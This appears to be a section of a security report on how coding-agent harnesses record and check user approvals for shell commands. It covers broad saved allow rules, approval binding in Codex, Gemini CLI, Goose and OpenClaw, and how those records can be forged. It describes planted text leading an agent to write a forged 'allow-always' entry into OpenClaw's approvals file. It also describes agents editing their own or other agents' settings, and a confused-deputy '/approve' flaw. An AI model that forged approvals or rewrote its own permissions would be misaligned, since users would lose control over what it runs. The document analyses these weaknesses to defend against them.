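People seem more willing to reject a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure attention to security. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that use plans to reduce the number of prompts. In the research system ACE, users make one decision on an abstract plan. In the coding agent Devin, they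 review the plan and then the finished code. Approving a plan doesn't fix the contents of the scripts the agent later writes, so those scripts still need a sandbox or a separate check.

Users also avoid prompts by writing permanent rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any command that launches Python or Node.js, which in practice is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. With such a rule, the harness would run any version of `report.py` without a prompt.

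Even a narrower saved approval may not identify the code. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight coding agents and found that Codex saves the beginning of an approved command, Gemini CLI saves the main command, and Goose saves only the name of the tool. These approvals can remain valid after the project has changed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

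OpenClaw's approval binding also depends on its settings. According to OpenClaw, commands on the host machine run without approval unless the operator chooses stricter rules, so an operator who keeps the defaults gets no prompt for `report.py`, even if the file has changed.

### Who can write the approval record

A harness has to save earlier answers to avoid repeating its questions. OpenClaw keeps its approvals in a JSON file on the machine that runs the commands. An entry can include the approved program, the command text, and a source such as `allow-always`.

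Suppose planted text leads the agent to include a line in a script that adds a new entry to this file, and the user approves the script. The entry can be identical to one that OpenClaw writes after a user clicks "allow always", and the documented fields don't include a signature. Someone who reads the file later therefore can't tell from the entry whether a person chose to allow the command. According to OpenClaw's documentation, approvals also don't make files read-only, and an approved command can change any file the host or sandbox allows.

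Adding a digest to the record would not solve this, because whoever edits the record can compute a new digest. A signature is stronger if the agent can't use the signing key. AGENTCAP creates an audit record as part of each authorisation decision and includes the record's identifier in the signed token, so an investigator can trace a token to the decision behind it. The signature shows that the policy engine issued the token, but it doesn't show that a person approved the call.

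Agent libOS keeps its audit records separate from its permissions, so a false record could mislead an investigator but would not authorise an action. Zhang does not claim that the records are tamper-proof.

Some products restrict changes to the agent's own settings. *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex's sandbox keeps the project's `.codex` settings folder read-only even when the agent is allowed to write to everything around it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific work that lets agents edit project files freely but always requires approval before they write to their own configuration, because doing so could change their permissions.

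Claude Code asks before it writes to its own settings folder except, according to Anthropic, in the mode that bypasses permission prompts and in some planning sessions. The bypass mode matters more because so many sessions start in it.

The code editor Zed lacked such protection before version 0.197.3. Its agent could create or change a project configuration file and so run commands that should have needed the user's approval (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-55012*, 2025). Willison points out in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025) that protecting each agent's own settings may not be enough on a machine with several agents, because one agent may be able to edit another's settings.

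The agent must also be unable to use the program that records approvals. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a client with only the right to send messages approve commands by sending `/approve` in a chat. OpenClaw checked for approval rights when a client used the normal approval function, but it passed the chat command through an internal client that already had those rights. This made the gateway a confused deputy, and protecting the approvals file would not have helped.

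A harness could get better evidence of a human decision by requiring something the agent can't operate, such as a security key the user has to touch. The program that saves the answer could run under a separate account, so the agent's commands can't change the file. The record would then show that a person had approved the command, but not that they had read it.
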